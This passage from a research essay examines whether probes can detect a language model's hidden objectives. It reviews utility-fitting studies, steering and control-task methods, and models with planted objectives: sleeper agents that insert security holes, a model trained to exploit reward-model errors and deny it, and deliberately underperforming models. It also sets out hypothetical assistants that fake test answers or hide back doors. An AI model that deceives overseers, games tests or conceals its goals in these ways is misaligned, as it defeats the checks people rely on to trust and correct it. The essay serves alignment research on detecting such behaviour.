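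P(x ≻ y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if a model chose at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

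Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the activations for single outcomes. As models got larger, the probes came to predict choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The model's own answers serve as the labels, so these probes are not label-free in a way that helps find a hidden objective. If the answers misrepresent what the model pursues, a good probe will reproduce the misrepresentation.

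Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models, some of them disturbing. For instance, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The consistency is hard to dismiss as noise, but it's less clear what the utilities represent. A model that answered according to what people generally consider good would also have few cycles in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another and suggested shared training data as the cause, which would fit this explanation too.

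The question's wording also leaves open whether the rejected outcome might still happen, so a model may be judging which outcome would be better news rather than which of two groups to save. Its answers could then be perfectly consistent without showing that it would make the trade.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect a model's work. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, promising in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the promise.

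| Comparison | Share won by the first condition, ties excluded (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2 |
| Strong appeal for effort, against no appeal | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5 |

The models' writing clearly improved when the prompt called for effort, but promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings.

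This is a good objection to treating fitted utilities as a model's goals, though the experiment measured only writing quality. Many of the comparisons involved saving people of different nationalities or religions, and a model might prefer one outcome too weakly to write a better essay for it. The harmful outcomes did affect quality, so the models responded to at least some consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which a model's preferences matched its donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on its task performance.

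Answers can also agree on which outcome is better but disagree on how much better it is. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, a $10 payment should make up for swapping the lamp for the clock. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers to such questions. The answers concerned a person's preferences, so they are not direct evidence about a model's own.

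### Measuring pursuit and ambiguity

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a way to measure how strongly a system pursues goals without trying to identify an inner objective. They define a policy as goal-directed if it is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states. Sparsity helps to exclude the trivial reward R_π, which rewards an action in every state. They tested the definition in small artificial environments. A high score would show that a policy appears to pursue something, but the definition counts many reward functions without choosing among them.

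*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a known task instead. It compares a model's performance on tasks in a simulated world of blocks with the best it could achieve given its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. Suppose random play builds a tower 2 units high and the model's measuring skills would allow a tower of 8. If it builds one of 5, it has achieved half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 by using them fully, so the score separates failure to use abilities from lack of ability, a distinction that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot make from the policy alone. But the score measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score would not reveal what other goal, if any, the model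 was pursuing.

Another response to ambiguity is to estimate how much of it remains. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, took language models and trained copies of them to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from the outputs. For each prompt, they compared a continuation o⁺ from the trained copy with a continuation o⁻ from the original, and assumed that the trained copy prefers its own text with probability

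P(o⁺ ≻ o⁻) = σ(αθ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]).

Here φ(o) is a fixed vector of features taken from the language model, θ contains the reward's weights, and α is a constant. They estimated a probability distribution over θ rather than a single best value. A wide distribution means many rewards fit the data.

They added the data in five rounds, and the estimated distribution became narrower each time. They then trained the original model on the average recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, the model produced evasive, broken text that scored well but wasn't useful. With rewards from the second round onwards, training reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true classifier did. This is evidence that the later rewards were close to the one used in training. On a helpfulness dataset, the recovered reward was higher for the right text in about 73% of pairs.

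The width of the distribution is less reliable than it looks, because Bou and colleagues approximated it by treating the weights as independent. Suppose one weight is for "red" and the other for "door", and the two features always have the same value in the data. We can then learn about the sum of the weights from the data, but not about their difference. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2, and no amount of this data should reduce it. Now suppose the data add 99 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) that each weight has when we hold the other fixed. For a normal distribution, the best approximation with independent weights gives each one a variance of 1/100, so the difference appears to have a variance of 0.02, a hundredth of what it should be.

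Real features rarely coincide so perfectly, and Bou and colleagues found greater uncertainty for unusual inputs. But in one of their comparisons, adding the data in rounds gave a far narrower estimated distribution than fitting it all at once, with similar accuracy. A narrow distribution could therefore reflect the fitting method as well as the evidence. Their test also compares the recovered reward with the base objective, so it doesn't show whether the trained model represents or pursues that objective.

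### Features that could pass a test for objectives

An imaginary coding assistant is trained with a reward equal to the number of tests its program passes. The table gives four ways of scoring the same five outcomes. The evaluator wants a program that works, and the saboteur is a character in a story the assistant has been asked to write. In training, longer programs tended to pass more tests.

| Outcome | Tests passed | Evaluator's approval | Saboteur's approval | Lines of code |
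|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program works except in one rare case | 9 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| The program works but lacks a feature | 7 | 7 | 3 | 150 |
| The program recognises the tests and fakes the answers | 10 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| The program works but has a hidden back door | 8 | 0 | 10 | 230 |
| The assistant admits that it could not write the program | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each column produces one of the 120 consistent rankings. The evaluator and the saboteur disagree on all ten pairs, so their rankings are the reverse of each other. The evaluator and the base objective disagree on five. Asymmetry and transitivity cannot distinguish between the four columns, and neither can the lottery axioms, since a model could average any of these columns over uncertain outcomes.

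A capable model might represent several of these objectives. It could track which behavior training rewards because this helps it predict feedback, whether or not it pursues the reward. The evaluator's wishes play the same role here as popular belief does in the search for truth. People's wishes are fairly consistent, language models learn about them from a great deal of text, and an assistant trained through human approval has a further use for them. Program length is a proxy, like "red" in the maze. Any of these could also be the model's real objective, which makes the search harder. A researcher looking for truth knows what a correct answer to an easy question looks like, but the right objective to look for may differ from one model to the next.

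Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that characters' goals can share a direction with the model's usual preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

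Gilg and colleagues then tested the probe while Gemma played an evil character. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics when Gemma was in its normal assistant role, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. A comparison probe, which used a separate model's representation of the text, did not reverse its ranking. They conclude that the direction tracks whatever the current character evaluates as good, rather than a fixed property of the task.

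The evidence does not suggest that all characters share one set of preferences. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, which is weak but better than assuming that the evil character shares the assistant's preferences. Transfer between Qwen's usual assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic was almost zero. Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of an underlying preference common to all the characters. Several orthogonal directions tracked preferences about equally well on familiar tasks, and the paper claims only that a preference direction exists, not that it is unique.

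The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained on choices between tasks. In Gemma, their average scores were about 1.9 standard deviations apart. One possible reason is that an honest assistant prefers to say true things. If so, searches for truth and for preferences could both find a general direction for "good", and neither set of consistency conditions would reveal the mistake.

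### How objectives differ from truth

A label-free search may work better for objectives than for truth, because a model can represent the truth of a statement without using it, but an inner objective must by definition affect which outputs or plans the model chooses. A researcher can therefore require a candidate to predict the model's choices and to change them when edited. Features that have no effect, such as whether a description mentions an animal, would fail. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma that passed both tests, although their edits had little effect in Qwen.

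Behaviour also provides evidence that the CCS loss does not use. To tell whether the coding assistant values passing tests or writing working programs, a researcher can offer it an easy way to fake the answers. Combining its choices from many such situations could rule out candidate objectives that ordinary training never distinguishes. No comparable experiment settles a scientific question that nobody can answer.

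This advantage is smaller for the most plausible rivals. An assistant that wants its programs to pass tests may still keep track of the evaluator's wishes, because an unhappy evaluator might shut it down or retrain it. The feature for those wishes would then predict and control its choices, even though the assistant valued approval only as a means to something else. If the assistant could tell it was being tested, the experiment with fake answers might not reveal the difference either. An objective must influence action, but many things that are not objectives also influence it.

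A more basic problem is that many models have no inner objective to find, and a language model might have different goals in different roles. A clear factual question, by contrast, has a right answer whether or not a model represents it. Gilg's evil character and Zhou and Ackerman's unmotivated essay writers both make it harder to assume that a model has a single, stable objective. A search for the direction with the lowest loss will return a direction even if there is no such objective. The consistency conditions could make this result more misleading, because a model with conflicting goals may still contain a perfectly transitive feature for something else, such as program length.

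A sign error also has different consequences for truth probes and objectives. A few known facts will usually reveal that a truth probe is inverted, whereas a sign error in an objective means confusing the evaluator with the saboteur. The model's choices can often expose this error, but only if we assume that the model is competent and chooses what it prefers. That assumption is least certain in situations the model has never faced, which is where its preferences matter most.

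A probe for truth only has to identify whether the answer to a yes/no question is yes or no, but a probe for an objective also has to recover how much better one outcome is than another, because that determines which risks are worth taking. Suppose two assistants both prefer finishing a task to stopping and asking for help, and prefer stopping to causing serious damage. The first assigns these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second assigns 1, 0.2 and 0. Each can take a shortcut that has an 80% chance of finishing the task and a 20% chance of causing the damage. The shortcut has an expected utility of 0.8 for both, so the first assistant stops and asks for help while the second takes the shortcut. A probe that recovered only their rankings, even perfectly, would give the same result for both assistants.

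## What a certificate needs beyond a detected direction

A label-free detector for objectives would rely on the following argument. If a model has an inner objective, the feature that represents it satisfies certain consistency conditions. This probe satisfies those conditions. Therefore, this probe reads the model's objective.

The argument is invalid, just as it would be invalid to conclude that 9 is prime because it is odd and all primes above 2 are odd. CCS relies on the same argument, with truth in place of the objective. When its conclusion is correct, it is correct because of other facts about the model and the data.

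### The missing premises

To reach the conclusion, we need at least five more premises:

- The model represents the property. A model without an inner objective gives a probe nothing to find.
- The probe can express that representation. A linear probe at one layer may miss an objective that the model stores nonlinearly or spreads over several layers.
- No rival feature satisfies the conditions equally well.
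- The selection rule prefers the right feature. This rule includes everything that determines which probe comes out, such as the loss, the scaling of the activations and the random start.
- All of this remains true in deployment, for the inputs and the version of the model that people actually use.

If several features fit equally well, the method still works as long as something else, such as salience, favours the right one. But Schouten and Bloem showed that the confidence loss favours directions with high variance, and there is no general reason why a model's objective should have the highest variance.

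A more flexible probe can more easily express the right feature, but also its rivals. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves an extreme version of this for methods that match an algorithm's steps to a network's activations. If the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm matches any network perfectly under mild conditions. In the experiments, even randomly initialised networks got nearly perfect scores. A researcher who suspects an objective is nonlinear therefore can't solve the problem just by using a larger probe.

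### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one model in ten has a bad objective, and a probe that reads the intended feature passes 5% of bad models and fails 5% of good ones. Suppose also that the probe has a 50% chance of reading an irrelevant feature, in which case it passes half of the models in each group. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 models.

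| Detector | Bad models passed (of 100) | Good models passed (of 900) | Chance that a passed model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly aimed | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| Guessing | 50 | 450 | 10.0% |
| Even chance of either | 27.5 | 652.5 | 4.0% |

Uncertainty about the target makes a model that passes the test about seven times as likely to be bad. The test is still better than no test, since 10% of untested models are bad, but it is much less reliable than you would expect from the 5% error rate.

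A lower consistency loss does not help much. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the probe is correctly aimed change by the factor

P(this loss | right feature) / P(this loss | rival feature).

If the rival can reach the same loss just as easily, the factor is 1 and the odds stay even. The loss can also fall without changing any of the probe's answers. In the earlier cat example, doubling the weights from (0, 0, 1.5) to (0, 0, 3) moves the two probabilities from 0.953 and 0.047 to 0.998 and 0.002. The loss falls more than 300-fold, but the probe still uses the same direction and gives the same answer.

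Using the same probe repeatedly doesn't help much either. Suppose a researcher tests each model on many prompts and takes the majority verdict. At best, this removes every random error from a probe that reads the intended feature, which then passes all 900 good models and no bad ones. If the probe reads an irrelevant feature that each model either has or lacks, repetition gives the same verdict every time, so it still passes 50 bad models and 450 good ones. Averaging the two cases gives 25 bad models among 700 passed, or 3.6%, so even unlimited repetition reduces the risk by less than half a percentage point.

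Evidence about the probe's target helps much more. If it raised the chance that the probe has the right target from 50% to 90%, and the error rate stayed at 5%, only 1.2% of the models that pass would be bad.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It argues that each has limitations when used alone. The CCS loss tests only coherence. Objectives are harder to certify in one respect, because they are not accurate or inaccurate in the way beliefs are.

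### Control tasks and random networks

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the activations already contain the answer in a usable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with activations from ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag. They called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks "selectivity".

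| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

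Control tasks therefore support the premise that the model represents the property, but their design matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags never depend on context. A real tagger must decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, while the best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a random task. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that the method could learn little. Activations usually identify the word, so they contain information about any tag that depends only on the word.

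More recent controls test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

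CCS trains without labels, so a researcher can't run a control that shuffles them. They could instead pair the "Yes" version of one question with the "No" version of another and check that the loss gets worse. But the loss would get worse for any feature that flips within the original pairs, including the sentiment direction in COPA, so this control wouldn't show which of these features the probe had found.

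Another approach is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently responsive brain regions with standard methods. The paper's test trains probes on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

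where k is the number of randomised networks whose probes do at least as well as the probe on the trained network.

The experimenters applied this to BERT, a language model from 2018, with B = 100. At every layer, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat that baseline only at the middle layers. The words carry much of this information, and some of it survives processing by a randomised network. Beating the baseline can therefore support the claim that training improved a representation, but a representation that fails the test may still contain the information.

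The comparison between trained and random models also depends on the measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without labels. Common quality scores were often similar for trained and random models. *SAEBench* (2025), however, found that the trained model scored better than the random one on most of its supervised measures, but worse on one.

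A random network is a useful baseline for testing an objective detector because it has no objective. If the detector reports one, it must be responding to something else. But passing this test is only weak evidence that the detector finds objectives, since it could be responding to other features that training creates, such as those for program length or the evaluator's wishes.

### Separating the target from its rivals

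Inserting a rival feature is the most direct test of the selection rule. If the probe follows the inserted feature, the rule has failed. If it doesn't, we know only that the method resisted this feature at this strength. In the experiments by Canavan and colleagues, adding extra punctuation did little harm, but adding a professor's opinion did a lot. Testing only punctuation might have made the method look robust.

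A few trusted labels can rule out rivals that nobody thought to insert. If a rival agrees with the right feature on a fraction a of randomly chosen questions, it matches all n labels with probability aⁿ. With 20 labels, a rival that agrees 80% of the time has a 1.2% chance of matching them all, but one that agrees 99% of the time has an 82% chance. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 labels, and no number of labels can rule out a rival that agrees on every question people can answer.

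For objectives, each label is a whole model whose objective is known, so 20 labels would require 20 such models.

Changing the input distribution helps when it makes the candidates disagree, as blue doors do for the maze agent. Disagreement can provide some evidence even without labels. Suppose two probes have equally low losses and disagree on 30% of new yes/no questions. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. Agreement is less informative because both probes may follow the same rival.

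To decide which probe is right, the researcher still needs labels or relevant behaviour. Canavan and colleagues found that training on easy labelled cases and relying on the result to transfer to hard ones doesn't reliably solve this. Testing under changed conditions also supports the deployment premise, but only for the changes tested. It provides little evidence about the model after further training, because the old direction may no longer carry the same information.

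### Interventions along the direction

Changing the activations and checking whether the model's output changes as expected is a stronger test than decoding. Jang and colleagues added their direction for judging whether an answer is correct to the activations three-quarters of the way through the network. They used the direction as it was before they removed the expression subspace. They measured the difference between the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) of the responses meaning "correct" and "incorrect". One unit in the table is one standard deviation of the training activations along the direction. The last column gives the rise in the share of "correct" verdicts when the added amount goes from −1 to +1.

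| Response that means "correct" | Logit shift per unit | Odds multiplied by | Rise in "correct" verdicts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.39 | 10.9 | 9.3 |
| "A" | 1.30 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| "B" | 0.46 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels shifted the logits by at most 0.005, so the effect depends on the particular direction, not just on disturbing the model. The verdicts changed less than the odds, presumably because the odds were already far from even on most questions.

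Swapping "A" and "B" tests whether the direction only favours the letter A. If it did, the shift would have been negative when "B" meant "correct", but it was 0.46, compared with 1.30 when "A" meant "correct". If we assume that the effects on the judgement and on the letter simply add up, the judgement effect is (1.30 + 0.46)/2 = 0.88 and the letter effect is (1.30 − 0.46)/2 = 0.42. By this estimate, about a third of the shift in the "A" condition comes from the letter. Nine-tenths of the way through the network, the shift in the "B" condition was −0.16, so whether the intervention appears to work can depend on the layer.

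These results support the premise that the model represents something related to correctness and that this representation affects its verdicts. But Jang and colleagues used labels to fit the direction, so the results don't show that a label-free search would have found it. A direction that represents what most people would accept might also shift the verdicts. Similarly, a direction that seems to represent the model's objective could instead represent what the evaluator wants.

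A successful intervention does not show that the direction is unique. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, consider steering, which means adding a vector v to the activations. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of derivatives. If there is a vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

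so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. In tests on two models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular vector to v changed the results by an average of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations.

The comparison of two ways to find a steering vector is harder to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that different directions work equally well, or that neither vector had much effect.

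*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that intervening on a direction can also change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Suppose one number in the activation changes from 0 to 1 with the property, but no later layer uses it. A second number is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. The network does its real computation elsewhere, so neither number normally affects the output. Now suppose we copy the activation's component along v = (1/√2, 1/√2) from an input with the property to one without it. The difference between the two activations is (1, 0), and its component along v is (0.5, 0.5). The intervention therefore changes the second number from 0 to 0.5, which alters the output.

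The paper suggests removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and repeating the intervention. Here, that would leave only the second number, which is 0 for both inputs. Copying it would therefore change nothing, and the original effect would disappear.

A larger effect is not necessarily better evidence. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) study methods that learn which part of an activation to copy from one input to another. On a set of templated film reviews, copying one learned direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the output three times as much as copying the entire activation. They prove that, to first order, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. Most of the excess disappeared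 when they trained the method to match the whole activation's effect instead of rewarding larger effects. Jang and colleagues did not choose their direction to maximise its effect, so this problem does not apply to their result.

Failing an intervention test doesn't show that a probe is wrong either. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions while holding constant how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Researchers therefore need to test detection and causal influence separately.

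### Failures that nobody notices

People usually find out that a classifier is broken when its errors cause trouble, such as when users of a spam filter find advertisements in their inboxes. When nobody can check a label-free probe's answers, there is little evidence that it works beyond a low loss, high confidence and plausible answers. A probe that reads a rival feature can produce all three.

In the calculation above, the guessing detector would pass half of the models while a correctly aimed one would pass 86%, so someone might notice that something was wrong. If the rival feature instead passes 86% of both good and bad models, the overall pass rates are identical and the failure is harder to notice. It also does more damage, because with an even chance that the probe is correctly aimed or tracks the rival feature, 5.3% of passed models are bad, compared with 4.0% when the alternative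 is guessing.

A probe that reads what evaluators would approve of may even look better than one that reads the right feature, because its verdicts will tend to confirm what evaluators already think of a model. A bad objective may also have no visible effect until the model reaches a situation where that objective favours different behaviour. By then, people may have relied on the probe's verdict for a long time.

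Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the confidently labelled examples they need to evaluate deception detectors, and that the workarounds they consider seem insufficient alone. Pressure to use internal evidence is also growing. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, rates behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a model has a capability but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective. That is a reason to look inside the model, but requiring internal evidence could make matters worse if an unvalidated probe would suffice.

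### Certifying a set of objectives

Many explanations can pass even strict causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every sub-network, and they found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each one's neurons as logic gates. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and tested whether editing the network had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, with 159 successful mappings onto the neurons in total.

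In further experiments, Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and the median number of interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained the network on up to four tasks at once. They accept that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear with scale. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique to be useful.

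A certificate can also include more than one explanation. When several fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. In the paper's example, a network has two copies of its input and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. We can't tell from ordinary behaviour whether the explanation should include the first copy, the second or both. If we set each copy to 1 separately and observe the output, only the explanation with both still fits. More tests can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations, as long as at least one candidate is exactly right.

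A certificate for a set of objectives would need to establish that the model's objective is in the set and that every objective in the set leads to acceptable behaviour in the situations covered. Suppose we know that the coding assistant from the earlier table values passing tests, the evaluator's approval or long programs, but we don't know which. If it can write either a program that fails in one rare case or a program that lacks a feature, all three objectives favour the first, so we can predict its choice without knowing its objective. But if it can also fake the test answers, it will do so if it values passing tests and won't if it has either of the other objectives, so the set is no longer adequate.

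A certificate can ignore some differences, such as the scale of the utilities, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every choice unchanged. The difficult part is showing that the set contains the real objective.

### Statistical claims and proofs

A statistical certificate would rely on a detector's record with other models. Suppose a detector misses 5% of bad models. It will catch n independently chosen bad models in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. A researcher would need to test the detector on 59 such models, with no misses, to claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. Measuring the false alarm rate would require a separate test on good models.

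Fifty-nine copies of one model, each trained on slightly different data, would probably not be enough, because the detector might succeed or fail on all of them for the same reason. The statistics also can't establish that the model being certified resembles the test models. The resemblance is especially doubtful if researchers planted the test models' objectives but the model being certified acquired its objective in ordinary training.

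A formal proof has no sampling error and covers every case that meets its assumptions. Tanyel and Ayvaz verified all their first-order results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. These proofs establish how the effects of different parts add up, but not whether a particular direction represents sentiment. A proof that a model pursues an objective would first need a definition of pursuit that applies to the network's weights and computations.

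Narrower claims are easier to prove. For a small enough network, researchers could list every explanation of a certain type and check whether only one fits. Méloux and colleagues did essentially this for the sub-networks in their XOR example and found that 85 fit.

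## Tests on models with planted objectives

Ordinary training doesn't produce models whose objectives are known, so researchers make their own to test detectors. They train a model to pursue some objective and to deny having it, then see whether a detector, or a team of people who don't know the objective, can find it. Most papers call such a model a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. Each model is labeled with the objective its makers meant to plant, so the label is wrong if the training failed to plant it.

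### How researchers plant an objective

The most direct way to plant an objective is to train a model on examples of the behaviour. The "sleeper agents" that Anthropic built in 2024 write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives the year as 2024. Smith and colleagues worry that such models could learn this behaviour as a reflex.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, wanted an objective that would also produce behaviour the model had never practised. They made up 52 mistakes supposedly made by reward models, which imitate human judgements and score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and research abstracts that presented these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47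 of them, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The intended objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it. To make the model hide this objective, they included among the 47 a supposed penalty for admitting that flawed training affects a model's behaviour, and they added prompts that tried to make it confess.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Within each half, they then trained some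 models not to confess using only examples of good denials, and the rest using examples of confessions to avoid as well.

Cooney started with an instruction describing the behaviour, such as secretly assuming the user is a woman. The model answered about 2,000 questions while following the instruction, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers to make them more consistent. Cooney then removed the instruction and trained the model on the edited answers, including its written reasoning, so the behaviour no longer depended on the prompt. This produced 13 models with seven types of behaviour, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

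### Checking that the objective took hold

A model that puts chocolate in recipes may have learned only that habit. To test whether the model had learned something more general, Marks and colleagues left five of the 52 reward-model mistakes out of the second stage of training. The model had read about these five but had never received a reward for exploiting them, yet it exploited them much more often after that stage than before. In another test, they put several news articles into the prompt, one of them about a new reward-model mistake, and asked a question about a different article. The model tended to exploit the new mistake in its answer, and did so more than it followed the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, when the article described those instead. This suggests it was not just following any suggestion. Models that had not been trained on the invented documents exploited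 the new mistake much less.

These are good tests of generalisation, but they establish only a behavioural objective. Marks and colleagues define an objective as something a model consistently pursues across many settings, and explicitly don't require the model to represent it internally. A method could therefore succeed on this model without finding an inner objective in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

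Sheshadri and colleagues mainly checked that each model showed its behaviour more often than untrained Llama did in 50 test scenarios. This doesn't show whether the model has a goal behind the behaviour. As further evidence, they note that models sometimes confessed readily before being trained not to.

To test a lie detector, researchers also need the model to know that its denial is false. Cooney surveyed seven earlier families of planted models with public weights and found limited evidence that they knew this. For the new models, Cooney kept only answers in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The training data included such reasoning, which a model might just recite, so Cooney also tried tasks unlike that data. In one, the model had to translate a user's sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 used the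 gender they had learned to assume 78% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so 60% of the time. An earlier planted model that was supposed to assume a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. The models that deliberately underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

As Cooney acknowledges, these checks restrict the test set to lies that some method has already detected, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection.

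### Finding the content of an objective

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. The model had an odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the reward-model mistakes and list more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
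| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Prefilled answers and autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Nothing | More than 70 |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, such as a reminder to itself not to mention something, and letting the model continue. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text the teams received, and Team 3 never used the model's weights.

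Team 1's method comes closest to a label-free search for an objective, because sparse autoencoders need no labels. A researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI that shows "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features was also active on documents about reward-model mistakes, and reading those documents revealed the objective.

The feature might only have matched one text about misbehaving AI to another, rather than revealing a secret in the model. Marks and colleagues later used a small, unrelated model to search the training data for texts close in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th even though the search used nothing from the audited model.

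Marks and colleagues found better evidence at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 features were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned reward-model mistakes. The search by meaning cannot find these features. The result is promising, but the researchers already knew the objective, and they formed their hypothesis about this marker only after seeing such a feature. Someone without that knowledge would have had 83 candidates and no label identifying the two that mattered. The two were also recognisable because the training data stated the objective in plain words. If a model picks up an objective gradually from many small influences, its training data may contain no such statement.

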